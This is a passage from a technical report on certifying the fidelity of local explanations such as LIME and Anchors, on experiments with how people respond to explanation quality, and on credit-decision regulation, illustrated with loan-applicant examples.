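Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest comparing explanation methods by the size of their regions. This comparison can mislead, because an uninformative explanation can have the largest region. The bank's model in the loan example returns only 0.70 or 0.40, so a surrogate that returned 0.55 for everyone would have a fidelity of 0.85 everywhere, and its region at θ = 0.75 would be unlimited.

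They also propose reusing one explanation for everyone inside its region. On HELOC, this cut the number of explanations by a factor of ten and saved about 80% of LIME's queries. But they counted a person as inside the region if only the top 60% of their features, as ranked by LIME, fell within it. When they required 80%, almost nobody else qualified. The certificate did not cover the people who received reused explanations, though the average fidelity of those explanations was above 0.75. Explanations computed separately for people inside the region shared 85% of their top five features with the certified one, compared with 77% for people outside.

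### Anchors

For models that return a label, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, certify a rule instead of a cube. The user sets a required precision τ, usually 0.95, and an error probability δ. The method looks for a rule A that the instance satisfies and for which

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Among the rules that qualify, it prefers the one with the largest coverage, which here means the share of perturbations that satisfy the rule.

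The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. Suppose the four combinations of debt and time in the job are equally common. The bank's model refuses only applicants with both problems:

| Rule for a refusal | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Large debt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large debt and short time in the job | 1 | 0.25 |

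At each step the algorithm looks for the best condition to add without wasting queries. It keeps a confidence interval around the precision of every candidate, and repeatedly queries the candidate with the highest estimated precision and whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit, until the two are far enough apart. It then compares the better candidate's interval with τ. The search ends if the lower limit is above τ, and the rule needs another condition if the upper limit is below τ. Otherwise the algorithm draws more samples.

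The number of queries depends on how close the rule's precision is to τ. Showing at 95% confidence that a rule's precision is at least 0.95 takes about 59 samples if the rule never fails, but about 2,700 if its true precision is 0.96. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its description of Anchors that the method may find no suitable rule if τ is too strict.

Longer rules apply to fewer cases. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on data from the lending site Lending Club, the rule for a bad loan has one condition, "FICO score ≤ 649", where FICO is an American credit score. For a borrower with a middling score, the rule also needs a range for the size of the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues say that rules may be longer still for cases near the decision boundary, and applicants who narrowly missed a loan are close to it. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default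 implementation minimises the rule's length instead of directly maximising coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation. Two rules of equal length can have very different coverage.

The main advantage of Anchors over LIME is that a reader can check whether the rule applies. Our applicant still can't use the rule to plan. It guarantees that the model will nearly always refuse people with a large debt and a short time in the job, but if she clears her debt, the rule no longer applies to her and guarantees nothing about her application.

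A rule with a precision of 0.95 still allows exceptions for one in 20 of the inputs it covers. Formal methods can remove these exceptions. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) finds the smallest set of words to add to a LIME or Anchors explanation so that no permitted change to the rest of the text alters the prediction. Methods like this usually need access to the model's internals and are hard to scale.

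### Boxes that allow a small share of errors

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) replaces the cube with a box whose sides can have different lengths, so the box can extend further along a column that doesn't affect the fit than along one that does. For the applicant who owes $21,000, the box could also end at $20,000 on one side and extend to much larger debts on the other. The paper also requires the surrogate to meet the tolerance in at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence, rather than everywhere in the box.

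That second change makes the guarantee easy to test. The method draws M random points from the box and accepts it only if every one passes, where

M = log(δ) / log(0.99)

For δ = 0.01, the test uses 459 points. If the explanation were wrong on 1% or more of the box, the chance of all 459 points passing would be less than 1%. The search tests many boxes, so the method uses a smaller δ for each test to keep the total chance of accepting such a box at 1%. In practice, the accepted boxes are about 99.99% accurate, because a box that was only 99% accurate would almost always fail the test.

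Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed grows like the number of ways to choose half the columns, which is 252 for 10 columns and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm instead finds a large box that may not be the largest. It first finds an interval for each column with the others fixed at the instance, then merges groups of columns, using the earlier intervals to limit the search. Within each merge, it looks for a box that contains many accurate points and no inaccurate ones, tests it, and tries again if the test finds a new inaccurate point.

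They compared this with a ball around the instance and a box that grows greedily outwards. The black box was a random forest and the surrogate a logistic regression. The paper reports volumes, which are hard to picture, so the table converts them to the side of a cube with the same volume, in standard deviations:

| Dataset | Columns | Ball | Greedy box | Merged box | Queries for merged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
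| Iris | 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 52,000 |
| Boston | 13 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 75,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 70,000 |
| Cancer | 30 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 245,000 |

These boxes are large enough to be useful, but the tolerance was generous because the surrogate counted as accurate wherever it predicted the same class as the forest, even if the probabilities were far apart. A bank that needs accurate probabilities should expect smaller boxes.

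Havasi and colleagues also used the boxes to catch false explanations. They took surrogates that gave an important feature zero weight and compared two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. The box was much longer in that feature's direction for the model that ignored it. They had left out instances where ignoring the feature made little difference, so the test was easier than a real audit. A short side also doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since the search sometimes misses the largest box and in one case returned a small box for an accurate explanation.

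### Real people inside the region

A guarantee over a box's volume need not hold for the people in it. In ten dimensions, real applicants may occupy far less than 1% of a box, because most combinations of income, debt and age never occur together. A surrogate could then be wrong about every one of them and still pass the 99% test. Conversely, an impossible loan file in one corner can stop a cube from growing. For tables, Anchors partly avoids this by taking the values of all columns outside the rule from the same real row. For images, it pastes other pictures over the hidden parts, and *GANchors* (2019) objects that the results don't resemble the model's training data.

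Regions can also be too small to contain anyone else's case. A cube that spans half the range of each of 23 independent, evenly spread columns holds about one record in eight million, while HELOC has fewer than 7,000 training records. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that this makes explanations very hard to check from outside. The proof concerns an auditor, or a group of customers, who can pool real cases with their predictions and explanations but cannot query the model at new points. They can test an explanation only if several of their cases fall in its region. In high dimensions the regions are often exponentially small, so they would need far more cases than they could collect. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports this result and applies directly to Anchors. An auditor who can query the model freely doesn't face the same obstacle, which is a good reason to give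 regulators that access.

Some newer certificates use real cases from the start, through conformal prediction, which sets limits from a held-out sample. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), the user chooses a confidence level, and the method keeps enough of the image to preserve the model's prediction at that rate. Higher confidence means a larger, less selective explanation. Methods that kept whole patches matched the chosen level more closely than those that kept single pixels. The usual conformal guarantee is an average over many images, so it can hold even when explanations for one kind of image often fail to preserve the prediction.

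*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) applies the technique to a system's operating conditions, certifying those under which the explanation remains stable and its faithfulness stays above a threshold. The paper's main point is that a prediction can remain certified under conditions where its explanation no longer is. A bank that has validated its model's predictions for a new group of customers would still have to validate the explanations.

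*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that a surrogate's average error over the neighbourhood limits its average error on the inputs to which it gives the same score as the instance. If these inputs make up a share p of the neighbourhood, their average error is at most the overall average divided by p. For example, if the overall average is 0.01 and p is a tenth, their average error is at most 0.10. A low error on these inputs doesn't guarantee a low overall error, because the surrogate can be inaccurate on the rest.

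### Choosing the threshold

The surrogate fitted to all four combinations of debt and time in the job has a fidelity of 0.925 for every applicant, so its region is unlimited at θ = 0.75 or θ = 0.9. The certificate would be correct, but our applicant wouldn't learn from it that the surrogate understates the effect of clearing her debt.

The fidelity threshold, θ, has to be based on the decision. If she clears her debt, the surrogate's output is only 0.025 below the bank's threshold, so its answer is reliable only if its error is smaller than 0.025. That requires a θ above 0.975. The surrogate doesn't meet that standard on her own file, so Ecertify would return no region.

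## Experiments on how people respond to fidelity and uncertainty

The bank could send our applicant the RMSE of 0.075 along with its surrogate, but the figure would help her only if she understood it and planned accordingly. If the bank sent the surrogate alone, she would have to notice the poor fit herself. Experiments can test whether people notice low fidelity without help, whether telling them about it changes their trust, and whether they then make better decisions. A change in trust isn't enough, because someone who becomes suspicious of every explanation will reject the good ones too.

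The evidence in this section is indirect. It comes from experiments on deliberately bad explanations, on uncertainty about the model's inputs, and on scores attached to other kinds of explanation. None of these experiments showed people a surrogate's R², RMSE or any other measure of how closely it matches the black-box model, and participants in the BayesLIME masking study never saw an interval.

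### Whether people notice a bad explanation

The most direct test is in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). The study asked participants to imagine running a company's social media account and looking for offensive tweets. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's prediction on the screen. Of 327 participants, 286 passed the attention check and finished the survey.

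Participants were in nine groups, one for each combination of three classifiers and three explanation conditions. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The least accurate was a copy of the most accurate, trained on reversed labels. Three groups saw faithful explanations, which highlighted the four words that most influenced the classifier. Three saw unfaithful explanations, which highlighted four random words, and the other three saw no highlights.

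To check the highlights, Papenmeier and colleagues deleted all the unhighlighted words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same label as before for 97% to 100% of tweets when the highlights were faithful and for 72% to 77% when they were random. Half the tweets were offensive, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Like the removal tests described earlier, this check doesn't involve a surrogate.

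Participants then answered a 19-item questionnaire about trust. The averages, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5, were:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Highlighting random words reduced trust more than highlighting faithful ones only for the classifier with 76% accuracy. The difference was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, and people also felt they understood the system less (2.9 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). With the best classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered trust by the same amount, and with the worst, neither affected trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people watch a system more closely once it makes a few mistakes. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure attention.

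The classifier's accuracy mattered much more than the explanation's fidelity. People rated the worst classifier as much less predictable than the best, although reversing its answers would have made it just as accurate. The smaller differences in the table deserve some caution, because the study divides its significance threshold by the number of groups (nine) rather than the number of pairs they form (36).

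People's behavior differed from the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often participants changed a correct label to agree with a mistaken classifier. For the best classifier, they did so in 36% of the possible cases with faithful words, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. The group with no explanation had reported the most trust, yet it was the least likely to adopt the classifier's errors. A faithful explanation can evidently make a wrong prediction more convincing. But the numbers are small. Each group had about 32 people, who each saw about one tweet that this classifier got wrong, so the gap between 36% and 6% comes from ten people at most.

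Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This was true of the classifier that was nearly always wrong, since people made an error by following it only 7% of the time. The result is less reassuring about the occasional errors of a good classifier, which are the errors most users will face.

A more serious limitation is that random words are implausible as well as unfaithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model's computation, from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable it seems. If the software highlights "the" and "on" in an offensive tweet, people can see that something is wrong without knowing how the classifier works, so participants may have been reacting to the implausibility.

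Papenmeier and colleagues call for tests with explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe a 2024 result of this kind from Sharma and colleagues. People rated a language model's responses as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful, provided they saw each response on its own. Our applicant also sees only one explanation. A surrogate that puts the effect of her debt at 0.15 looks as sensible as one that puts it at 0.30, so she can't tell from the explanation whether it is faithful.

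Experts may not do much better. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists use two tools, SHAP and InterpretML, through six pilot interviews, close observation of 11 data scientists and a survey of 197. Jude (2020), summarising the paper, reports that data scientists tended to over-trust both tools. That does not show that they overlook a poor fit, because InterpretML was used to build generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. People can read such a model directly, so it needs no surrogate and has no approximation error. If data scientists over-trusted these models too, they were making some other mistake.

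### Showing the uncertainty or reducing it

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested how people respond when they see a range around each feature's contribution. Participants played quality inspectors at a winery, who had to accept wines that deserved more than 50 points out of 100 and reject the rest. A neural network predicted each wine's quality from five chemical measurements, two of which, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain.

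This uncertainty has nothing to do with how well the surrogate fits. In a linear explanation, a feature's contribution is its weight w times its value x. If the inspector knows x only to within ε, the contribution is

w · (x ± ε)

The weight is fixed, so the range would be the same however well the surrogate matched the network. BayesLIME's intervals, in contrast, describe uncertainty in w.

Wang and colleagues compared showing this range with reducing it. To reduce it, they refitted LIME with an extra penalty,

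λ · Σ (σⱼ · wⱼ)²

where σⱼ is the uncertainty in measurement j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the weights of uncertain features, and other features take up some of the difference. For one wine, alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3, while that of sulphur dioxide rose from 0.9 to 1.4. They call this suppression.

The network itself didn't change, so it still relied on alcohol as much as before. Suppression therefore gives a less accurate account of the network in exchange for one that varies less with measurement error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some users may wrongly conclude that a suppressed feature hardly matters. They also report that suppression can improve "expected faithfulness", measured by

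E[ (f(x) − g(x + ε))² ]

where lower is better. But this compares the surrogate's output for a noisy measurement with the network's output for the original one. A surrogate that returned f(x) for every wine would get a perfect score of zero without explaining anything. The measure rewards insensitivity to noise, which is different from local fidelity.

They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of 270 people who took the screening quiz, 147 passed, and the analysis includes 131. Each person used two of five versions of the system, judging 15 wines with each. One version showed only the predicted score. The others added plain contributions, contributions with ranges, suppressed contributions, or suppressed contributions with ranges. In both suppressed versions, people could hover over the chart to see the original contributions.

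Adding ranges to the plain contributions slowed people down, from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine. The ranges did not significantly change the number of correct decisions, which was 12.0 out of 15 with ranges and 12.6 without. They also did not significantly change trust, confidence or how helpful people found the system.

Suppression had larger effects. Average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree", and correct decisions rose from 12.6 to 13.9. However, participants' own estimates of the quality scores were not significantly closer to the true scores. When ranges were added to the suppressed contributions, trust was almost as high, at 1.87, but participants did not make significantly more correct decisions than with plain contributions.

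The system was on the right side of the threshold for all 15 wines, so anyone who always followed it would have made every decision correctly. These gains therefore don't show that suppression improves judgment. The participants who saw suppressed contributions apparently deferred to the system more, which could have led to more mistakes if it had sometimes been wrong. Wang and colleagues say they didn't evaluate whether people's trust was appropriate. Their results show that trust can rise when an explanation understates what the model relies on, so applicants' trust isn't a good way to judge a bank's explanations.

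The ranges also affected people differently. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw ranges gave estimates about 2.1 points from the system's score if they described themselves as comfortable with uncertainty, and about 3.6 points away if they were less comfortable.

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them students, while they used the system. One participant believed that a low vinegar taint should improve a wine. The system gave it a contribution of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She reasoned that the true contribution could be positive and raised her estimate by a whole point. Others focused on the lower end of the range to be safe. A few counted the same uncertainty twice. They had already seen the range for the total score, but they became less certain when they saw how much each feature contributed to it. Our applicant could similarly pick whichever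 end suited her if the interval around the effect of her debt were wide.

### Quality scores beside explanations

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a score can improve decisions. The study used vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, a situation a blind user might face. They then judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

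The paper introduces two scores for such explanations. For "Visual Fidelity", the language model GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. "Contrastiveness" measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. Visual Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the picture, not how well it matches the model, as fidelity does for surrogates. An explanation can therefore describe the picture perfectly and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

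The study used 100 questions from each of two datasets. For each dataset and each way of presenting the scores, He and colleagues collected 300 judgments from 30 people. On the first dataset, A-OKVQA, showing people the product of the two scores worked best. People who saw the product with the explanation were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the explanation. Their rate of believing wrong answers was 15.4 points lower, and their rate of doubting right ones was 5.3 points lower. Showing either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about 2 to 4 points.

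Another group saw a random number presented as a score. The real scores led to more accurate judgments than the random ones, so the benefit didn't come merely from seeing a number. However, the accuracy figures exclude every "unsure" response. If a low score led people to say "unsure" about the hard questions, accuracy on the remaining ones would rise without anyone judging better.

The product was useful because it helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On A-OKVQA, it averaged 0.30 higher when the model was right. On the second dataset, VizWiz, the difference was only about 0.06, though He and colleagues report similar trends in people's judgments there. In a further test, they showed different scores under the same label and found that scores closer to the actual rate of correct answers led to better decisions. How close the scores were to that rate accounted for about 60% of the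 variance in accuracy, but this figure is very rough because they compared only four kinds of score.

A surrogate's R² might not help in this way, because it measures how well the surrogate fits the black-box model, not whether that model is right. People may confuse the two. In a study by He and colleagues, participants saw the same numbers labelled as Visual Fidelity, Contrastiveness or simply the AI's confidence. Accuracy and over-reliance hardly changed, so participants seem to have paid little attention to what the number was supposed to measure. If applicants read an R² of 0.95 the same way, they could take it as a sign that the bank had judged them correctly. This extrapolates from a different kind of explanation, but it is a good reason to put "this figure doesn't tell you whether the decision was right" next to any fidelity score.

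### Arguments for and against an answer

A system can also give users reasons to doubt an answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would understand an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

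There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. The results, in percent, were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
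| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The table doesn't support this very well. Compared with showing the answer alone, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, was 21 points for both traces and two-sided arguments, and 6 points for the answer alone. Two-sided arguments made people more sceptical of all answers than traces did, which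 helps when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) when they saw the two-sided version. These figures contradict the paper's statement that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure without an explanation to participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter, but participants in every condition were recruited for that limited knowledge.

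Most of these differences could also be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so two rates must differ by roughly 14 points to be clearly distinguishable, or by more if each person's judgments tend to be similar. The two-sided version lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points. The main text reports no significance tests.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how faithful an explanation was or how accurately they judged the answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the reasoning trace in 56.5%. Yet a separate model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterward, so they weren't a record of how R1 reached its answer. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly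 (56% compared with 67%). Any method that uses people's ratings to train software to withhold explanations could therefore reward persuasiveness.

### Numbers, ranges, warnings and omission

Only a few of these studies compare ways of displaying the same information. He and colleagues compared numbers with text. Instead of the Visual Fidelity score, some participants saw which details of the explanation the verifying model had confirmed and which it had not. They believed fewer wrong answers than people who saw the number, and their judgments were somewhat more accurate. For Contrastiveness, the text listed other answers that the explanation could support, and people who saw it were less accurate than those who saw the number. For a surrogate, the equivalent of the more successful text would be a sentence about what the explanation misses, such as "clearing your debt would help you about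 twice as much as shown here", but none of these studies showed participants a sentence like that.

Ranges have helped people less. Wang and colleagues first drew each range as a violin plot, which is widest where values are most likely. In a pilot study, many people had trouble learning to read the plots well enough to pass a comprehension test, so the main experiment gave the range as a plus-or-minus number. People could read that, but it didn't improve their decisions, as the wine results show. The format may have been part of the problem, since the paper cites earlier research in which dot plots helped people understand probabilities. A credible interval around a feature weight is harder to interpret than either of the formats Wang and colleagues used, because the reader also has to know that it excludes approximation error.

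Confidence scores for predictions are a closer parallel to a fidelity figure. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which these scores brought people's trust into line with the model's reliability, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. When two predictions had the same confidence, people couldn't tell which was wrong. Similarly, a single RMSE could make our applicant suitably cautious about the surrogate, but she couldn't tell from it whether the weight on her debt is too high or too low.

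None of these experiments tested a plain warning that an explanation fits poorly, and the nearest evidence is about language models. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. They also cite work by Bo and colleagues, who tested several ways to keep people from relying too much on a language model's advice. These reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. A warning on every explanation would probably have the same problem. A warning that appears only when the measured error is large has a better chance of working, because it helps people tell which explanations fit poorly.

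Results are mixed on whether leaving out the explanation helps. In the tweet experiment, people who saw no highlights were the least likely to follow the best classifier when it was wrong. In the wine experiment, people's estimates were further from the true scores without an explanation than with one of any kind. In the exam experiment, people who saw only the answer made the fewest correct judgments. In all three, the version without explanations left out good and bad ones alike, so none tested what would happen if a bank withheld only surrogates with a large error.

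In a direct experiment, participants would receive surrogates of known fidelity, some good and some bad, and predict what the black-box model returns after a specific change, such as clearing a debt. Some would see the surrogate alone, and others would also see its RMSE, an interval or a warning. A final group would see no surrogate when the error was above a limit. The researchers should score the good and bad surrogates separately, since a display that made people doubt both wouldn't help. They would need about 350 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in correct predictions. The exam experiment had 200 judgments per group, eight from each person.

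## When an explanation is insufficient for a decision

A lender approves anyone whose model score is at least 0.60, and a loan applicant scores 0.62. He wants to know whether buying a car on credit before the lender's final check would lose him the approval. LIME's surrogate for his file has an RMSE of 0.05 on fresh perturbations, so its typical error is two and a half times the 0.02 margin between his score and a refusal.

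With the car loan added, the surrogate gives him 0.59, which would be a refusal. If the surrogate's errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model would really refuse him is only 58%. The same calculation for some other changes gives:

| Change to his file | Surrogate's output | Chance that the model refuses him |
|---|---|---|
| A new credit card | 0.61 | 42% |
| The car loan | 0.59 | 58% |
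| A missed payment | 0.56 | 79% |
| Loss of his job | 0.50 | 98% |

He can use the surrogate as a warning about losing his job, but not to identify which of the smaller changes would reverse the decision or to confirm that any of them is safe. For 95% confidence that the lender would still approve him, the surrogate's output would have to be at least 0.68, which is higher than his score today.

Even these figures are optimistic, because real errors may not follow a normal distribution. Whatever their distribution, at most one file in 20 can have an error above about 4.5 times the RMSE, or 0.22 here, so the surrogate's output would have to fall below 0.38 before he could be 95% sure of a refusal. This limit applies to a file picked at random from the neighbourhood, and the surrogate's error may be unusually large for the file with the car loan.

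He would not see the problem from R². If the model's outputs in his neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 0.20, R² is 0.94, which most people would take for an excellent fit.

### What the software shows

LIME users can get very different warnings about poor fit depending on whether they use the Python or R version. The Python version calculates R² but leaves it out of the standard charts. Its "verbose" setting prints the surrogate's prediction, which the user can compare with the model's. The R version, whose manual is on the package archive CRAN, includes R² in its results table and prints it above each explanation in the standard plot as "Explanation Fit".

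Neither manual recommends a minimum R², which is reasonable because no single minimum would work. An R² of 0.94 is too low for the man with the car loan, while the flat surrogate for x² at x = 0 was good enough for most purposes with an R² of zero. ELI5 does advise users not to trust an explanation when the surrogate's score is low, and it warns that a high score may only mean the generated data were "too easy and uniform".

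Google's Vertex Explainable AI service explains models that run on Google's cloud, using methods based on Shapley values. It returns a field called approximationError with each explanation, and Google Cloud's *Improving explanations* recommends considering a change to the settings if this value exceeds 0.05.

The field's name is misleading here. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute, so the service estimates them, and Google Cloud defines the field as the error this estimation causes in the features' contributions. It does not measure how well a surrogate fits the model. More computation can reduce the error, so it is closer to sampling error than to what researchers on surrogates call approximation error.

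For integrated gradients, one of the service's methods, Google adds up the contributions and compares the total with the difference between the model's outputs for the instance and the baseline. This can catch mistakes. Suppose a neural network's score drops by 0.30 as debt rises from $19,900 to $20,100 and is flat otherwise. The method adds up slopes at, say, 50 points between a debt of zero and the applicant's $21,000. The points near the drop are nearly $300 apart, so they could all miss it. The contributions would then add up to zero even though the output changed by 0.30. The field would show this error, and using more points would fix it.

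But an explanation can pass this check and still mislead, as the Shapley values for the first loan applicant did. A limit of 0.05 also doesn't depend on the decision, so an error of 0.04 would pass even though it is twice the margin of the man with the car loan.

Google's other rule of thumb can even lead him away from the baseline he needs. The service's documentation suggests that the user might need a different baseline if the outputs for the instance and the baseline differ by less than 0.05. But he wants to know what is keeping him above the cut-off, so a natural baseline is an applicant who scores exactly 0.60, only 0.02 below him. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* advises choosing a baseline relevant to the question, because the contributions can change significantly with the baseline, and this advice suits his case better.

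Writers can also mistake a high fidelity score for evidence that the model's predictions are reliable. Nanduri and colleagues give a language model LIME and SHAP results, along with information about explanation quality, and ask it to write a five-point summary for non-specialists. Their abstract describes fidelity and stability as nearly perfect and says this makes their model of buildings' energy use "very reliable", although that model has an R² of only 0.67 against the real data.

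### What the rules require

The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues is non-binding guidance. It sets no numerical standard for explanation accuracy, partly because researchers were still developing the measures in 2021 and partly because the right amount of detail depends on the audience. A short explanation may be easy to understand but leave out details an expert would need, so the report allows flexibility in how people measure accuracy.

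Under another of the report's principles, knowledge limits, a system should identify cases it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably, and should not give a judgment on them. For example, software that classifies birds should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple. The principle concerns the system's answers, but the same reasoning applies to explanations. If LIME's surrogate fits badly for one applicant, the software could report that it has no reliable explanation for her.

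In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, applied this requirement to machine learning in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Under the circular, a lender was not excused because its model was too complicated to understand, and it could not use a complex algorithm that prevented it from giving accurate reasons.

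In an endnote on methods such as LIME, the Bureau said that because these explanations only approximate the model, lenders had to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. It added that validation might not be possible with less interpretable models. The circular did not specify a measure of accuracy or a threshold.

Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice that listed "large debt" and "short time in the job" could satisfy the regulation even if the surrogate behind it halved the effect of the debt. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason, and LIME could cause that omission because skewed data can lead it to give a debt no weight. Changing each factor in the real model to see whether the score moves is therefore a more useful check on a notice than calculating the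 surrogate's R².

The circular also explained that the notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to let people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. Someone who wants to improve her credit needs to know roughly how much each change would help, but the regulation doesn't require the lender to tell her.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among dozens of documents that the Bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. The Federal Register notice (2025) gives general reasons for all the withdrawals. The Bureau wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it believed that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that had never been binding. The notice contains no criticism of the endnote about surrogates. It describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the Bureau promised not to enforce or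 rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the Act or the regulation, so lenders still owe refused applicants accurate reasons. The Bureau did amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21 according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, not notices of refusal. The duty to validate arguably still follows from the regulation itself, since a lender that takes its reasons from an approximation can't know they are accurate without checking. That argument seems right, but it is no longer in the Bureau's guidance.

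Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct inaccuracies. These rules would help our first applicant if the bank had recorded her debt wrongly, but they wouldn't help her find out how her debt affects her score.

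The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for a lender to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Neither article sets a minimum level of fidelity for these explanations. The accuracy in Article 13 is the system's, so a developer could report excellent accuracy and still supply poor explanations.

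The high-risk duties, including Article 13, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the original text also set its start date as August 2, 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so applicants may have difficulty using it before the other high-risk rules apply.

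### Learning to reject poor explanations

If there is no rule for deciding when an explanation is too poor to use, software might learn to decide from examples. Some models already pass a case to a person when they are too uncertain to make a prediction. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations with a method called REX, which withholds both the prediction and the explanation when the explanation is likely to be bad.

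REX is a classifier that screens the explanation software's output before the user sees it. For each case, it receives the features' contributions and measurements of the explanation's stability and faithfulness. Faithfulness is measured here by testing whether the highly ranked features are necessary and sufficient for the prediction. REX learns from explanations that people have labelled good or bad, and gives each new explanation a quality score. If the score is below a threshold τ, the user sees nothing.

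People can also flag individual contributions that look wrong, and REX uses the flags to create extra training examples. It slightly changes only the flagged contributions in a good explanation, or only the accepted contributions in a bad one, and keeps the label the same. The classifier then learns which features matter to the raters.

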